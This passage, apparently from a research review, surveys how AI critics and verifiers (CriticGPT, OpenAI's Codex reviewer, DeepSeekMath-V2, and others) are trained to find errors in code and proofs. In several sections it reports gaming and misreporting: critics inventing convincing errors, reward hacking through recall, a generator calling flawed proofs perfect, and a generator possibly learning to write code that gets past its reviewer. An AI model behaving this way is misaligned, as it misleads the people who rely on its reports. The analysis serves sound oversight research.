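The planted bug makes rating much easier. Someone rating critiques of ordinary code has to find the bugs to know which critiques missed them, and many ordinary answers have no serious bug. A contractor who has just planted a bug knows of at least one real error and what a correct explanation of it should include. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique had found the known bug than on any other question. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, according to GPT-4, which stood in for the human raters in that test.

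However, the planted bug is the only one raters know about in advance. If a critique also reports another problem, the rater has to work out whether it is real. The reward model also learned from raters' overall rankings rather than their answers about the planted bug, and raters agreed less on the rankings.

Planted bugs were also more severe on average than the ones models make, and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT learned not to report many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The supervised critics in RL4F and SCRIT had a similar problem with artificial errors, so reinforcement learning doesn't remove it.

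### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

CriticGPT caught the most planted bugs, and ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to act as a critic, also caught far more than the human reviewers did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The team thinks the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because some didn't know the Python libraries involved and some of the bugs were hard. The team acknowledges that better reviewers could surely beat these models.

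The margin was smaller for natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had noticed.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% |

These shares count ties as half and have standard errors of two to three points, so none of them is probably due to chance. The first two are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract correctly gives 63% as the preference over human critiques, and OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), correctly gives the same figure as the preference over ChatGPT's.

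The natural bugs somewhat favour the human reviewers, because a person had already found every one of them. For the same reason, this test can't show whether CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people overlook.

A preference for CriticGPT's critiques doesn't mean they found more bugs either. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs. It made fewer claims, but a larger share of them were true. ChatGPT had received much more training, though, and CriticGPT was both more thorough and more accurate than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale.

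CriticGPT's results also complicate the 2022 finding that models recognise more flaws than they can explain. OpenAI trained classifiers to predict whether code had been tampered with. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they could explain many bugs that the classifier had missed.

### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

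A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese's team control this with a method they call Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). CriticGPT writes each comment under a quoted passage of code, so the program can make it comment again by adding the mark that opens a new quotation. The search then works as follows:

1. The critic writes four versions of its first comment.
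2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
3. The critic extends each of these in four ways with another comment. The search again keeps the best two and repeats this step until it has run four rounds.
4. The search picks one critique from all 28 that it has produced.

The final choice goes to the critique with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of highlighted passages

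where m is a bonus for each passage. Suppose the critic has written two critiques of the function with the repeated list. Critique A reports only the planted bug. Critique B reports it too, but adds that the function crashes when n is 0. That is an invented error, because the function simply returns an empty list. With invented scores from the reward model, the totals might be:

| Critique | Reward score | Passages | Total with m = 0.2 | Total with m = 0.6 |
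|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted bug only | 2.0 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| B: planted bug and false crash | 1.6 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The search chooses A when m is below 0.4 and B when it is above. A high bonus does harm here because B's second comment doesn't describe a real bug. If the bug had been real but the comment had still lowered the reward model's score, the same bonus would have kept it. The bonus sets how much a comment can lower the score and still be included, whether or not the comment is true.

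The team tried four settings, which produced between two and five highlighted passages on average. For most results, they used the setting that averaged four. They don't know which setting is best for training other models. To find out, they would have to collect new human ratings with each setting and train a model on them, which they considered too expensive.

The researchers also tested whether people could improve the trade-off. Reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. People working alone produced the fewest invented errors and nitpicks, followed by people with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. People were much more thorough with CriticGPT's help than without it, but no more thorough than CriticGPT alone.

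This is partly because reviewers often deleted the critic's comments but seldom added any, so they removed some of the invented errors without adding much that the critic had missed. Reviewer and critic together still did better than the critic alone at any search setting, because the critic alone could make fewer false claims only by becoming less thorough.

Raters don't seem to have given the combined critiques much credit for this. They preferred the combined critiques to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT's own. The difference is within the margin of error, and the figures don't come from a direct comparison of the two. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the overall rating, which the reward model learned to predict, penalises invented errors heavily enough.

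### What raters can't see

In one published example, the task is to open files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the path begins with those characters, so it would also accept a file in "/safedir-private". CriticGPT correctly points this out and also warns about symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file elsewhere. Its first suggestion, a function that compares whole folder names, fixes the first problem but not the second, because it doesn't follow the links. A rater would need to know Python's file functions quite well to notice that the second problem remains.

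Another example is a program for encrypting messages. CriticGPT's critique includes the claims that the program imports its encryption library under the wrong name and that it throws away the tag that would show whether someone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critique's comments describes an invented bug, but they don't say which. The claim about the tag is correct, so the claim about the library name is more likely to be the invented one, though it sounds just as expert.

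OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing invented errors. If a kind of false claim regularly convinces raters, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and reinforcement learning will make the critic produce it more often. McAleese's team found fewer invented errors in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's, so training on the ratings must have reduced some of them. But people also counted these errors, so an invented error that convinces raters is rewarded in training and then counted as a real bug in the test.

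Raters can also overlook the same errors as the critic. Apart from the planted bug, they can penalise a critique for missing an error only if they notice that error themselves. Training therefore puts little pressure on the critic to find the subtle errors that people most need help with.

One experiment suggests that critics can sometimes draw attention to such errors. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

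The comparison exaggerates the effect of the critiques, because the 24% refers only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general. Some of the second raters may also have accepted a critique that was wrong.

A test with a known right answer gave a worse result. The team showed contractors two programs for a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Seeing critiques of both programs didn't significantly help them. The critiques came from an early critic without the search method, which wrote only one for each program. The team suspect that one was too few, since they had to sample many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart. Still, this is their only test in which the result didn't depend on someone's opinion of the critique.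 CTRL's critic, trained on unit tests, did help with contest problems, but its critiques went to another model rather than to people.

### The reviewer that OpenAI deployed

By late 2025, OpenAI had a code reviewer in daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as part of Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT, which her team say was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use. CriticGPT was given a single short piece of code, while the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs.

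The team chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A correct comment about a trivial bug can be less useful than an uncertain warning about a serious one. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug now would save an hour later, the comment is worth making when its chance of being correct is above (5 + 10) / (60 + 10), or about 21%. If catching it would save only 4 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when it is certainly correct.

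When a critic supplies the reward for training a coding model, Trębacz and colleagues have the opposite priority and accept more false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. They therefore treat the deployed reviewer as a separate training task, but they don't describe the reward they used to train it, so it is unclear how much of CriticGPT's method remains.

Access to the codebase made a large difference. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With the full codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved the results further. The team's charts show GPT-5.1-Codex ahead of GPT-5 on both precision (the share of comments that are correct) and recall (the share of real bugs found).

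The team reports that engineers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and that more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive. In October 2025, the system was reviewing over 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

These figures are in one way more informative than contractors' ratings, because the author knows the code and has to work with the result. But an author may make a harmless change to satisfy a false comment, or postpone fixing a real bug. Authors can also misjudge a comment. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalls several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong, and found to be right only after an hour of close study. Even the very experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written.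 CriticGPT's raters had much the same job, and they had a reliable answer only for the bug they had planted.

Acceptance rates also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz's team measured recall on a set of known bugs, but an earlier version of the reviewer had found those bugs and people had then confirmed them. A high score shows that the new version can find them again, but the test leaves out bugs that every version misses. The team do report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but they don't give a number.

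The code generator and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots, or the generator could learn to write code that gets past the reviewer. To watch for this, the team compare how often authors make changes after the reviewer's comments, which was 46% of the time for Codex's code and 53% for human code. The team consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. This comparison would not expose a bug that both the generator and the reviewer overlook, because the reviewer would not comment on it.

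## DeepSeekMath-V2: checking that the reported errors are real

Human raters at least have a chance to notice an invented error, whereas a judgement reward ignores the reported errors altogether.

Here is a flawed proof that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd whole number n:

- Step 0: n³ − n = (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
- Step 1: These are three consecutive whole numbers, so their product is divisible by 6.
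- Step 2: n is odd, so n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, and the product is divisible by 4.
- Step 3: The product is divisible by 6 and by 4, so it is divisible by 6 × 4 = 24.

The statement is true, but step 3 doesn't follow, because 12 is divisible by 6 and by 4 but not by 24. Suppose critique A identifies this error, while critique B rejects the proof because of step 1, on the grounds that three consecutive numbers need not include a multiple of 3. Three consecutive numbers always include one, so this error is invented. Both critiques call the proof wrong, so they earn the same judgement reward.

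### A second model that grades the critique

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes this loophole and a way to narrow it. The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 proof problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. A reasoning model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0.

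The critic, which the team calls a verifier, writes an analysis of the proof that lists any faults, and then predicts the grade. In the first stage of training, which used GRPO, its reward was

R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the predicted grade and s is the experts' grade. R_format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. This is a judgement reward with partial credit, and critique B would earn all of it.

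The experts then graded a set of the critic's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the predicted grade. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are false and 0.5 if only some are. If they all hold up, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its grade doesn't fit the faults. The critic's reward became

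R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. If the experts gave the divisibility proof 0 and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes, the rewards are:

| Critique | Predicted grade | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: step 3 doesn't follow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: false claim about step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: both claims | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D: no faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

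The meta-verifier gives Critique D full marks because it is instructed to pass any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious ones. Meta-verification therefore catches only invented errors, leaving only R_score to discourage missed ones.

The change also affects what happens when a proof seems flawed but the critic can't find the fault. Suppose the proof deserves a score of 0.5. Under the first reward, the critic got 1 for inventing a minor fault and predicting 0.5, but only 0.5 for reporting no faults and predicting 1. Under the second, it gets 0 for the invented fault and still gets 0.5 for reporting no faults and predicting 1. This could lead the critic to miss more errors.

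That doesn't seem to have happened. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic predicted the experts' grades as accurately as before. If each analysis scored 0, 0.5 or 1, between 15% and 30% of the analyses were flawed at first, and between 4% and 8% afterwards. The share must have been higher among analyses that reported a fault, since those that report none pass almost automatically.

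However, the meta-verifier produced these quality scores, and the critic had been trained to score well with it, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Experts would have to grade analyses from before and after this training to show how much of the gain is real. The team also trained the improved critic to do the meta-verifier's job, so that one model could write critiques and check them. But if the model makes a false claim when writing a critique, it may also accept that claim when checking one.

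### How the critic trains the proof writer

The critic's main purpose was to provide a training reward for a generator that writes proofs. At first, the reward was simply the critic's grade for the proof. But when Shao's team asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the critic could easily find flaws. The team therefore rewarded the self-assessment too:

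R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

R_Y is the critic's grade for the proof. R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, R_score × R_meta, with the critic's grade now standing in for the experts'. This gives:

| Critic's grade for the proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Names the fault, predicts 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Claims the proof is perfect | 0.50 |
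| 0 | Names the fault, predicts 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Claims the proof is perfect | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing the fault pays better still.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the critic needs newly graded proofs to keep up. Experts graded these at first, with several of the critic's analyses to help them. The team later automated the work:

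1. The critic analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure assumes that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training. The team says that the automatic grades agreed well with the experts' judgement, but gives no figure.

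People still wrote the grading rules, graded the first proofs and the first analyses, and spot-checked the automatic grades. The procedure is weakest when the critic misses an error every time, because the proof then gets a grade of 1 and the next version of the critic learns to accept it. More meta-verification can't help, because it only checks errors that the critic reports.

Experts also graded the finished system's work on competition problems. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The generator started with 64 proofs per problem and used critiques to revise the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping once a proof passed all 64 checks. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed, and on the others the generator usually identified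 real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the model can tell sound proofs from flawed ones, but weaker evidence about the effect of meta-verification, since the experiments include no generator trained without it.

### How often correct verdicts have bad reasons

Tang's team suspected from reading RefCritic's supervised critiques that correct verdicts often rested on flawed reasoning. Newer work measures this for other models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test with 888 model-written proofs at university level. Experts marked the faults throughout each proof instead of stopping at the first, because the first slip often isn't the one that invalidates the proof. They separated fatal errors from slips that are easy to repair.

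Kong's team gave critics two scores. The first counts only the verdict. For the second, a separate model compares the critic's reasons with the experts' notes. When given those notes, the model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. The table shows how often critics rejected invalid proofs, and its last column shows the share of those rejections in which the critic's reasons failed the model's check.

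| Critic | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for adequate reasons | Correct rejections with inadequate reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |
| Average of 11 settings | 57.5% | 45.2% | 21% |

About one correct rejection in five therefore lacked adequate reasons. The figure includes incomplete reasons as well as false ones, so it overstates how often the critics invented the error. Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the invalid proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons were nearly always good.

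Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter critic with GRPO, once rewarding only the verdict and once rewarding the reasons as well. The critic rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs before training, 67.3% after training with the first reward, and 72.1% after training with the second. It accepted 76% of valid proofs before training and about 66% after training with either reward. Rewarding the verdict alone therefore produced roughly three quarters of the gain in rejections, much as the judgement reward did in RefCritic.

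The remaining 4.8 points amount to fewer than five of the test's 94 proofs. Still, they suggest that rewarding the reasons can improve the verdicts too, which it didn't do at DeepSeek. The difference may arise because Kong's grader has the experts' notes during training, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier judges each reported fault without them.

### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that choose the better of two answers. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picks the right one, but its critique describes both as factually correct and the winner as better organised. According to the human reviewer, the losing answer contains historical mistakes.

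The team compared such judges' reasons with critiques written by people. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% by a 7-billion-parameter model trained for judging. By contrast, models solving MATH-500 problems very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

Wang's team explains the contrast by the number of options: a mathematical problem has many possible answers, whereas a judge has only two choices and can easily guess. A critic of mathematical solutions also chooses between two verdicts. The contrast probably depends on difficulty too, since ProcessBench's experts found a wrong step in about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that looked correct.

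To reward the judge's reasons, the team has a language model extract the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human one, then scores how well they match using F1. The judge gets 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus of λ (at most 1) if the F1 score is above 0.5. CRITIC-R1 compared critiques mainly by shared words, so comparing arguments should be fairer to a sound critique that is worded differently. The team considered scoring only recall, the share of the human arguments that the judge also makes, but found that this encouraged reward hacking. A judge could presumably raise its recall by listing every fault it can think of, true or false.

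Adding a bonus for a sound reason deters invented reasons less than multiplying the rewards for choice and reason, as DeepSeek does. Suppose a model writes four critiques of the same pair of answers. One has the correct choice and a sound reason, one has the correct choice and an invented reason, and two have the wrong choice. With a bonus of λ = 1, the rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO gives the critique with the invented reason an advantage of +0.30, so training makes it more likely. With multiplication, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage is −0.58. With the bonus, its advantage is negative only when most of the other critiques in its group are as good or better.

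Even so, two reasoning models trained with the bonus made better choices and wrote better critiques than the same models rewarded only for correct choices. Because human critiques are expensive, the team also trained a model to predict the reward without a human critique, and kept updating it as the judge's critiques changed. This approach worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data.

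The team used human critiques because models can be poor judges of whether a critique is sound, at least when it concerns the quality of chatbot answers. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed 36 critiques correctly without help and 45 when it could compare them with the main points of a human critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini went from 24 to 42. This may be less of a problem for DeepSeek's meta-verifier, because it was trained on expert grades and faults in a proof are less a matter of taste.

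### Penalties that miss some invented errors

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, which appeared at the ACL conference, trained a single model to solve a problem, critique its solution and then correct it. The reward for a critique is

m/n + h

where n is the number of corrections that the model writes after the critique, m is the number that reach the right answer, and h is a penalty of −1 for a "hallucinatory" critique.

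The penalty depends only on whether the critique's verdict matches the correctness of the solution's answer. A critique is penalized as hallucinatory if it finds fault with a solution whose answer is right, or finds no fault with one whose answer is wrong. When the answer is wrong, reporting any fault at all avoids the penalty, so a critique that blames step 3 of the cosine solution would earn 3/8 if three of eight corrections happened to reach 152. A critique that finds a genuine mistake in a solution with a right answer is penalized as if it had invented the mistake.

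The results don't clearly show that the penalty prevents false alarms. After training, Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.7 points of accuracy by correcting wrong answers but lost 6.4 by changing right answers to wrong ones, a larger loss than with any of the four other methods Bao and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-Math-7B lost only 3.0 points this way, less than with any other method. Removing the whole reward for critiques lowered average accuracy by about five points for both models. The team varied the size of the penalty but still rewarded or penalised the verdict in every variant, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

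### Finding the error or solving the problem again

A refinement reward can penalize some of the invented errors that a judgement reward misses, because false criticism often doesn't help the generator correct the solution. But suppose critique B adds some advice after its false claim about step 1: "Note that one of n − 1 and n + 1 is a multiple of 4." Their product is then divisible by 8, and since the whole product is also divisible by 3, it is divisible by 24. A generator can easily turn this into a correct proof, so the critic would receive the full refinement reward despite wrongly reporting an error in step 1.

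The critic can give that advice just by solving the problem itself and passing on the method. This may explain the large rewrites that followed CTRL's critiques. DeepSeek's check on the critique would give B no reward, however good its advice, but would give full reward to a critique that names the error without helping to fix it. The two rewards therefore complement each other.

Four kinds of test can help to separate finding an error from solving the problem again:

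- **Planted errors.** Someone alters one step of a sound solution but keeps the final answer, so a critic that only compares answers will approve it.
- **Right answers reached by wrong steps.** These work in the same way, with mistakes that models make naturally.
- **Problems the critic can't solve.** If it still names the error, it can't have done so by comparing the solution with its own.
- **Blind grading of reasons.** A grader compares the reported error with a known one, without seeing the critic's advice or whether the revision succeeded.

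*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) tests an automatic judge by planting errors in valid records of how models analysed software for security weaknesses. It uses planted errors because nobody has labelled the ones that occur naturally in such records. Like CriticGPT's planted bugs, these errors may differ from natural ones.

For the second kind of test, someone has to label every step. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) gives a suitable definition, in which V is 1 for a sound step and 0 for a step with any reasoning error:

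correctness of the solution = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ

A single wrong step makes the product zero, even if the final answer is right. Proof problems come close to this test. The statement to be proved is usually true, so a critic's own proof of it doesn't show whether the given proof is valid. Therefore, when models in Kong's test reject a proof and give adequate reasons, that is fairly direct evidence that current models can find errors.

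The same work is also relevant to problems that critics can't solve. For 31 problems from doctoral qualifying exams, Kong and colleagues compared how often each model wrote a valid proof with how well it judged other models' proofs. Better provers were better at rejecting invalid proofs for adequate reasons, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings. But they tended to accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49), so proving ability was only weakly related to the overall judging score (0.21).

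Solving a problem and finding errors in other solutions seem to draw on related skills, but neither is simply a by-product of the other. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote a valid proof in only 5.7% of its attempts, yet it rejected 32.5% of the invalid proofs for adequate reasons. Most of these rejections probably concerned problems that it usually fails to prove. By contrast, on the larger sets of problems, faulty reasoning and gaps in structure caused fewer than a third of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs, but almost nine in ten of the invalid proofs it accepted contained such errors.

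Bao's experiments fit the view that critics need some ability to solve the problem. Self-critique improved the two models' results by about 18% on medium-difficulty MATH problems, but by only 8% to 9% on the hardest. However, each model also wrote its own corrections, so on hard problems it may have found errors but failed to fix them.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) come closest to the fourth test in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They directly compare the errors a critic reports with errors that people have already identified, so no revision affects the score. They used Hard2Verify and a new collection of 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. For each proof, they count the known errors that the critic finds and the reported errors that match no known one. For the mathematics papers, the second count is only an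 upper limit on invented errors, since a paper may contain mistakes that its authors never noticed. On Hard2Verify, as on ProcessBench, the comparison covers only which step the critic rejects, not its reason for rejecting it.

Their own method first has a model rewrite the proof as small modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks the modules one at a time. One olympiad proof first showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later module treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the check caught the mismatch. Because each check covers only one module, solving the whole problem again would help little.

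The method reported fewer false errors on both collections than the same model did when asked to judge the proof as written. Both approaches found around 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify, and the method found more of the errors in the papers. The team ran every check several times and kept any error reported in at least one run, so extra runs find more real errors but also add false ones. DeepSeek's automatic grading reduces that risk by having the meta-verifier confirm each reported error.

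### When a critic's verdicts train another model

When a model is trained on a critic's verdicts, the kind of mistakes the critic makes matters more than the number. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic training rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. Wrong approvals that the model can learn to bring about are more dangerous. Even when they are rare at first, they can halt the model's progress or make its real performance collapse. A critic may also get worse as the generator improves. In one study they cite, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weaker generators but only 17% of those from stronger ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove for a simplified form of training that the reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. They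 also prove that no one can detect this from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every approved answer were right. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the approved answers independently. In DeepSeek's last two rounds of training, the experts who spot-checked the automatic grades did this.
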